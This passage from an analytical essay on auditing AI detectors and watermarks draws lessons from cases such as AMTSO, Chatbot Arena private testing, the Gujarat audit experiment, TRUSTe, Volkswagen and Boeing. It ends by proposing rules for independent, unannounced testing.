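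The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in August 2019 but allowed NSS to revise its complaint. The court's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* found no facts in the complaint plausibly suggesting that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy. ESET had even voted against the standard. NSS had also failed to show harm to the market as a whole. NSS dropped the case that December and shut down in October 2020.

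The judge ruled on whether the complaint alleged enough for the case to continue, and never heard evidence on whether a boycott existed. So the dismissal doesn't mean that the standard is good or that the vendors behaved well.

### Does AMTSO improve tests or tame them?

AMTSO has good reasons for wanting a plan published in advance. The plan commits the tester as well as the vendors, since the tester can't change the scoring after seeing the results. It also lets vendors point out mistakes before they damage anyone's reputation. AMTSO's general principles, which call for unbiased tests, properly checked samples and conclusions that follow from the results, are also sensible. Many of the old magazine reviews would have failed to meet any of these three requirements.

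The distribution of votes is harder to defend. AMTSO acknowledged in court that vendors outnumber testers among its members. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) explains that if one group holds most of the votes, even a 70% majority for a standard may show agreement only within that group. The department took no position on whether the vendors had broken the law, but it urged the court to examine the facts before deciding whether to give AMTSO the special protection that US law offers to balanced standards bodies.

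NSS's concern about tailoring was also reasonable. Suppose a test plan says a laboratory will run AI detectors on 1,000 student essays in the first week of March. A vendor could lower its threshold that week to catch more AI-written essays, then raise it again to avoid complaints about false alarms. If the test also counts false alarms, the lower threshold would worsen that part of the vendor's results, but the vendor might still benefit overall.

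A laboratory can publish its method before a test and keep the samples, the accounts and the exact dates secret until the test is over. This keeps most of the benefit of advance notice and avoids most of the danger. To measure how much notice helps vendors, the laboratory could run a test with and without a warning and compare the scores.

AMTSO's standard probably does more good than harm when testers are free to ignore it. But vendors can use it to control testers if they refuse to deal with those who don't follow it and ban unapproved tests in their licences. A similar body for AI detection could reduce this danger by giving vendors no more than a third of the votes and dividing the rest between testers and buyers.

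### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have also shaped a test by taking it many times and publishing the best score. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and make only one public. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

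Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually one that got lucky. If chance errors follow the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* points, the best of *N* equal versions will on average score too high by

*c* × *σ*

where *c* is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a few hundred to a thousand votes each, *σ* might be 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it is.

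Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena itself by entering two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected much of the criticism. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. That is true and suggests the copies may be equally good, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company could still publish the higher score and gain four places.

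The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since *σ* falls to about 6 points with that many votes and the formula then gives roughly 14.

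LMArena added that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. New votes do correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of a company that has chosen a version especially good at pleasing Chatbot Arena's voters. LMArena sees that kind of selection as a benefit, since it helps companies find models that people like. But a buyer who wants accurate answers may care little about what voters like, and a company that tries 27 versions has a better chance of pleasing those voters than one that tries a single version. The maker of an AI detector can train ten versions and advertise the best result, gaining both from luck and from choosing the version that best suits the test, and there are no new votes to correct its figure.

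Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. According to a company announcement, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies in September 2025, and its annualized revenue from them had passed $30 million by that December.

Chatbot Arena has had a case much like Qihoo's. In April 2025, its operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version of Llama 4.

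Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that publishes a score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it isn't. Scores from private tests count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and a company can't halt the test of a public model. But companies can still test several versions privately, and Arena sends them those results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a permanent public record of every score and a limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time.

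### Rules for testing AI detectors

These cases suggest several rules for anyone who tests an AI detector or pays for a test:

1. Buy the product anonymously, through the normal sales channel and with the default settings. This is impossible for detectors that only approved organisations can use, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's for text. The report should then say that the vendor knew who was testing.
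2. Keep the samples secret until the test is over. A vendor that runs the detector on its own servers sees every text the tester submits and could train on it, so each round needs new texts.
3. Repeat the test at irregular intervals, and whenever the vendor changes the detector. A vendor can prepare for one week in March more easily than for the whole year.
4. Publish every result, including those for versions the vendor later abandons. If that isn't possible, state how many versions the vendor tried.
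5. Settle the right to publish before the test begins. The vendor should receive the disputed samples afterwards and have perhaps two weeks to point out errors, and the report should include its reply. It should have no power to stop publication. A large buyer, such as a school district, can insist that the vendor remove any ban on testing from the licence before it signs.

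## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

A school district can set rules like these because it is the customer for the test. In most audits the customer is the company being audited, which picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Accountants, pollution inspectors and security assessors have all worked under this arrangement, so there is plenty of evidence about its effects.

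### Why auditors go easy on clients

An auditor who fails a client may lose it, while one who wrongly passes a client often gets away with it. Leniency pays when

*V* > *q* × *D*

where *V* is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, *q* is the chance that a false report comes to light and *D* is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose an auditor makes $20,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for another five years by passing it. *V* is then $100,000. If one false report in 50 comes to light, the auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost more than $5 million.

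Reputation can raise *D*, because a report from an auditor with a bad name is worth little to anyone. But the audited company chooses the auditor, and it may prefer one known for leniency. Liability also raises *D* if people who relied on a false report can sue, though auditors often limit it by contract. Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years, lowers *V* but doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, because the auditor's next client also chooses its own auditor.

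The bias need not be deliberate. Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Credit ratings provide some evidence that money matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

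Such comparisons can't rule out that other differences between the agencies explain the results. Duflo and her co-authors, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, ran an experiment instead.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

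The rules already included several of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit only 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

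The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
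3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

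Each part changes a term in the inequality. Random assignment brings *V* close to zero, because the plant can't reward a lenient auditor with more work. Back-checks raise *q*. If an auditor falsified readings at ten plants and each had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of escaping every back-check would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Paying for accuracy makes a false report expensive for the auditor even if the regulator never strikes anyone off.

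### What the auditors reported

To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Suspiciously, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit.

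| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last row is the difference between the share of readings within the limit in the audits and in the back-checks.)

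The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants together in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also strongly influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

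The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants. The regulator's approach to enforcement probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest audit. An accurate test of an AI detector would likewise change little at a company that faced no consequences for a bad result.

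### How far the result carries

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The best clue about a single part is that when pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. But all the auditors under the new rules got the new pay scheme at once, so something else that changed that January could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. For instance, without back-checks, auditors could easily take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

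The study also covered only two years and small or medium-sized plants in one state. About nine in ten of the plants that filed audits were textile factories, and roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, under either set of rules. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors. The cost was modest, at about $1,300 per plant against estimated benefits of $7,300, although the researchers call these figures tentative.

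The results convinced Gujarat to change its system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. The plants still pay, but J-PAL says the price is fixed. Having a company pay its auditor is less of a problem when the company can't choose the auditor or change the fee. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since the change.

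A similar system could work for AI detectors. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and a regulator or industry body would choose a laboratory at random to run the tests. A second laboratory would repeat a fifth of them. If each repeat cost as much as the original test, this would add 20% to the testing bill.

This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. First, an engineer can measure the same chimney in the same way as the auditor, but a detector's error rates depend on the texts in the test, so two honest laboratories that collected their own texts could disagree. The back-check would have to use the same mix of texts or, preferably, a random sample of the original set. Second, random assignment needs enough auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only two or three laboratories can test watermarks, each will expect to be assigned the same vendor again,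 though it will still gain nothing by flattering a vendor that can't choose its auditor.

### Passing card security and then losing the cards

Computer security is a closer comparison to AI detection, because the people who rely on an audit usually can't tell how good it was. Shops and payment companies that handle bank cards must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, written by a council that the large card companies set up. Big merchants show each year that they comply, often by hiring an outside assessor.

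Trustwave, an American security company, was one of the largest assessors. It passed the payment processor Heartland in April 2008, shortly before thieves began stealing card data in one of the largest thefts on record. That July it passed another processor, RBS WorldPay, about three months before criminals used stolen data to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) reports that Trustwave also approved the retailer Target in September 2013, weeks before hackers installed malicious software on its network. Digital Transactions reported that Target's finance chief told the US Senate its systems "were certified as compliant" that September.

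A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he had done about one assessment a week and often saw mistakes. He said staff on a salary of $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by completing as many assessments as possible. Others in the industry said Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling more profitable security services to the same clients. Heartland, one of Trustwave's clients, had also agreed in 2005 to refer its own customers to Trustwave in return for commission.

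The breaches alone don't show that the audits were bad. Trustwave had done thousands of assessments, most with no known trouble afterwards, and a large assessor will have some clients that are breached even if its audits are good. A fair comparison would need the share of each assessor's clients that later suffered a breach, but Visa and Mastercard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret.

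Heartland's chairman, Bob Carr, said the assessors had overlooked an entire data centre, and that even a correct assessment would probably not have stopped the theft. Heartland may have made the assessors' job harder. It had found malicious software on its office network in December 2007, but an internal Trustwave email suggests Heartland told the assessors only about a weakness, not an attack. The attackers later moved from the office network to the payment systems.

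In Target's case, even Trustwave's role was disputed. Two banks sued both companies in March 2014, then withdrew their suits within days because of what *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (Larose, 2014) calls an erroneous allegation against Trustwave. Trustwave's chief executive had written a letter denying that the company monitored Target's network or ran its security, but eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* points out that he didn't mention whether it had audited Target.

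Liability has been a weak and slow check on these assessors. A lawyer told the Star Tribune that most of their contracts limit what a client can recover. Two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million tried to get the money back from Trustwave. One contract capped Trustwave's liability at the fees Heartland had paid, but also promised compensation for certain failures. In March 2024, almost 16 years after Trustwave had passed Heartland, a Delaware judge left the main questions for trial. In another case, over a breach at the payments company Euronet, the court threw out an insurer's claim that Trustwave had given an implied warranty of accuracy (JD Supra describes the ruling).

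A school that relies on an audit of an AI detector would be in a weaker position than Heartland because it wouldn't have a contract with the auditor. The audit contract could fix this by giving schools a right to sue over careless testing, with a cap on damages high enough to matter.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Some certificates are worse than useless because the companies that most want them deserve them least. TRUSTe, an American company that began as a non-profit, sold privacy seals for websites to display. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared 924 sites with the seal to about 528,000 without it, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for spam, unwanted software and similar problems.

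By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, but only 0.17% of trustworthy sites did. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less when they saw TRUSTe's.

Edelman explains this as adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from looking respectable than a well-known shop does, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. It also collected fees of up to $7,999 a year only from the sites it certified. By one count, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any site to make a change as a result.

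TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both statements could be true even if the seal still attracted worse sites than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's privacy rules. But most people who saw the seal probably didn't know how narrow its rules were. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

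Stricter checks may help. BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. The advantage could be luck with numbers this small, and Edelman's estimate for more complex sites suggests the opposite effect. The bureau's slow checks also created a backlog, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants. An audit body for AI detectors could have the same trouble if vendors can choose a quicker competitor.

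In November 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had misled consumers. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it advertised. TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of the reviews due, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called this far too low to deter anyone. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC replied that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it didn't do. A penalty of that size gives an auditor little reason to do the work, since it may roughly break even if caught and profit if not.

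### The Delve allegations

A more recent case is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. Software companies often need one to win large customers. A Type I report describes a company's controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software that used AI to collect the evidence and prepare the reports in days instead of months. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March an anonymous group, DeepDelver (2026), published *Delve*, which accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. The group alleged that Delve then sent its customers to firms that approved the reports without real checks.

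DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) says that Delve denied fabricating reports and that its chief executive called the allegations misleading. It also says that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver a large set of internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. The allegations remain unproven but are specific enough to examine.

According to Cyber Matters, a security blog, the leak showed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical mistakes, and that none of the 259 Type II reports recorded a security incident. Auditors commonly use templates, so similar wording is weak evidence by itself. DeepDelver also alleges that conclusions were written before the customer had supplied a description of its business, which would be much harder to explain.

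The likelihood of 259 reports without an incident depends on how common incidents are, though the blog treats such a result as close to miraculous. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident worth reporting, the chance of no incidents would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. If each had a 1% chance, as might be true of small start-ups that report only serious incidents, the chance of no incidents would be about 7%.

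An honest auditor would struggle in this market even if every allegation against Delve were false. The start-up wants a pass quickly, the software company has promised one, and the auditor depends on the software company for more clients. Only the start-up's customer wants a strict audit, and the customer has no part in hiring the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. Clarence Chio, who runs the security company Coverbase, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that a report can differ greatly from what happens inside a company. Chio has a commercial interest, but the card breaches support the point.

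When an AI detector comes with an audit report, a buyer can ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor, how many of that auditor's reports found a serious problem, and whether the auditor will confirm directly that it did the tests.

### Enron and the ban on consulting

Trustwave's critics complained about an assessor that sold other services to its clients. US accounting faced the same complaint after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts and overstated its profits, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. If Andersen stood to lose both fees, *V* was more than double what it would have been with the audit fee alone.

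The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. They can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. That committee, made up of independent directors, also appoints the auditor, so managers no longer choose who audits their figures. The Act also set up a public board to inspect auditors. It didn't require companies to change audit firms regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of this.

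The evidence for the consulting ban is mixed. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated figures. Other researchers disputed their methods. The same year, Mark DeFond and his co-authors found that auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. In 2004 William Kinney and his co-authors found no consistent link between corrections to companies' published accounts and the fees those companies paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audits, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections.

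One explanation is that an auditor learns about a company by doing other work for it, which may offset some of the harm from the extra fees. These studies compare companies that chose to buy consulting with companies that didn't, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment. Audit fees alone may also be enough to make an auditor lenient, in which case a ban on consulting leaves most of the problem in place.

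For AI detectors, the case for a ban on consulting is stronger where the consulting would undermine the test itself. A laboratory that helps a vendor tune its detector will later be testing its own work, and may have shown the vendor what kinds of texts to expect. It would be reasonable to bar a laboratory from selling such help to any vendor it tests, for perhaps two years before and after the test. But the ban would be a poor substitute for taking the choice of laboratory away from the vendor.

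### When the auditors missed what a public log could show

Another approach is to rely less on auditors and publish enough for outsiders to find mistakes. The best example comes from web security. When a browser connects to a bank, it must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's site presents a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and in general any authority can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority can put users of any site at risk.

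Certificate authorities have to pass regular audits, which they pay for. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had passed its audits when an intruder broke into its systems in the summer of 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for google.com to spy on people in Iran, and about 300,000 internet addresses there appear to have encountered it. Investigators later found weak passwords, outdated software and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser saw a warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

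Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a copy to two or more logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the certificate. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without them.
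4. Website owners, or services that act for them, search the logs for certificates in their own names. A bank that finds one it didn't order can raise the alarm.

A log must also make it hard for its operator to remove an embarrassing entry. It does this with hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's fingerprints together and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together gives a single fingerprint, the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. Anyone with a copy of C can then recompute the root and check whether it matches the published one. For a log of a million certificates, such a proof needs only about 20 fingerprints.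 The operator can use a similar proof to show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, but couldn't produce that proof after deleting an entry.

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and at first reported 23 unauthorised certificates. Google found more after a few minutes with the logs, and Symantec eventually admitted to more than 2,500. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find another group of improper certificates. Google then investigated and questioned at least 30,000 certificates that Symantec and its partners had issued. Symantec called that figure exaggerated and said the number was 127. By the end of 2018 Chrome no longer trusted certificates from Symantec's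 old system, and Symantec had sold its certificate business.

Symantec had been through regular audits in those years. The audits were still necessary alongside the logs, because a log can't show whether an authority protects its keys or supervises its partners. Logs shorten the time before someone can notice a false certificate, but they don't prevent one. DigiNotar's false google.com certificate existed for about seven weeks before the public heard of it, and with compulsory logging Google could have seen it within a day or so. A small website whose owner never checks the logs gets much less protection. A log operator could also show different versions of a log to different people, so those who monitor the logs need to compare the roots they receive.

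### A public log for AI marking

The idea transfers most easily to provenance metadata, which also depends on signing certificates. If every certificate for signing Content Credentials had to appear in a public log, a newspaper could search the log for certificates issued in its name and find any that let a forger sign pictures as the newspaper. Software that displays the credentials would have to reject unlogged certificates, as Chrome does for websites.

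A log could also record how a vendor runs a watermark or post-hoc detector. Each entry would give the date, the models covered, the threshold, the tests the vendor had done, and a hash of the detector's software and secret key. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the key, but an auditor with confidential access could later use it to check that the running system matched the entry. A vendor that changed its threshold just for a test would have to record the change and its reversal, or risk an auditor finding the mismatch. The log would also preserve the results of versions that performed poorly.

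Such a log would have a weakness that Certificate Transparency doesn't. A browser can refuse an unlogged certificate, but a teacher who receives a verdict from a vendor's server can't tell which software produced it. An auditor the vendor hadn't chosen would still need to make unannounced inspections.

The log would also do little for a student who is falsely accused. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but a student who knows who wrote the essay can't prove it from a list of thresholds and hashes. Publishing hashes of everything an AI model had written wouldn't help much either, because changing one word changes the hash. It would be more useful to log disputed flags, without names, and how each dispute ended. A school could then check whether a detector's advertised false-positive rate was consistent with the number of flags that other schools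 had overturned. Edelman made a similar proposal for privacy seals, in which regulators would make the certifiers publish complaints or regulators would collect the complaints themselves.

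## When the vendor certifies itself

Some rules rely on vendors to certify themselves, without an outside auditor. Most toys and machines sold in the EU carry the CE safety mark on this basis. The AI content-marking rules that took effect in Europe and California in August 2026 also leave testing to the vendors.

### Why regulators accept it

Cost is the most obvious reason for regulators to let vendors certify their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking all of this work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

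Self-certification is also quick. AI companies release new models so often that a regulator who had to approve each watermark would either delay the releases or approve most watermarks with little scrutiny. The vendor's engineers usually know the product better than an inspector, too. OpenAI found for itself that its text watermark was weak in Romanian, and could strengthen it immediately.

Self-certification fails if a false declaration carries no risk. The standard has to be specific enough that a tester can say a product falls short. Someone other than the vendor has to repeat some of the tests without announcing which ones. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, by a wide margin if checks are rare. If an authority checked a random tenth of all vendors each year, a vendor would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without a check.

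### Volkswagen and the predictable test

In the United States, carmakers test new models themselves and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a definite standard of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, but the test was weak because it took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, and followed a published pattern of speeds.

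Volkswagen installed engine software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full when these readings matched the official test, and turned them down in ordinary driving.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, helped expose this fraud by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads.

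| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Mostly within the limit |

Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the portable equipment read too high or that no diesel could keep its emissions low in traffic.

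The ICCT published the results in May 2014. They didn't prove fraud, because a faulty part could also make a car pollute more on the road, and Volkswagen offered such technical explanations for more than a year. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Outsiders with cheap equipment had been able to find the discrepancy, but Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels.

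In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of roughly 590,000 cars. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 per car. The company would have had much less to fear if it had expected penalties on the German scale everywhere.

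The EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it would add tests under conditions it wouldn't announce, and the EU began requiring road tests in 2017. The same precaution will matter for AI marking once there is an official benchmark. If the benchmark used a fixed, public list of prompts, a vendor could apply a stronger watermark whenever it received one of them.

### The Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

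The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the safety rules. The FAA can keep any part of the work for itself, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

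The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to play down anything new in the cockpit. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in that role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

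Boeing also kept a test result from the regulator. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that at least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the slow response, but found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

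Defenders of delegation can point to an official panel, which concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, and to how much safer flying became during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger of MCAS if they had worked from the same incomplete documents. But the representatives had the information missing from those documents, and although their job was to protect the FAA's interests, their pay and promotion depended on Boeing.

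Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new representative at a large aircraft maker and give the representatives contacts among its own staff.
- Managers at these companies break the law if they interfere with a representative's work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including the details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.
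- The FAA can't delegate decisions about certain critical features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but the panel found that opportunities for it remained. A rule against pressure is difficult to enforce when the company it binds also decides on people's careers.

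In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million of this, about 0.24% of Boeing's 2018 revenue. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

An AI company's watermark testers are in a similar position if a bad result would delay a launch. The EU's AI Act helps them somewhat by extending the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but it has no equivalent to the American ban on interfering with the people who do the checking.

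### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure it is detectable as AI-generated. The technology they use must be effective, reliable, resistant to changes in the content and able to work with other companies' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost, the kind of content and how far the field has advanced. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

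The duty began on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, systems already on the market had until 2 December, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

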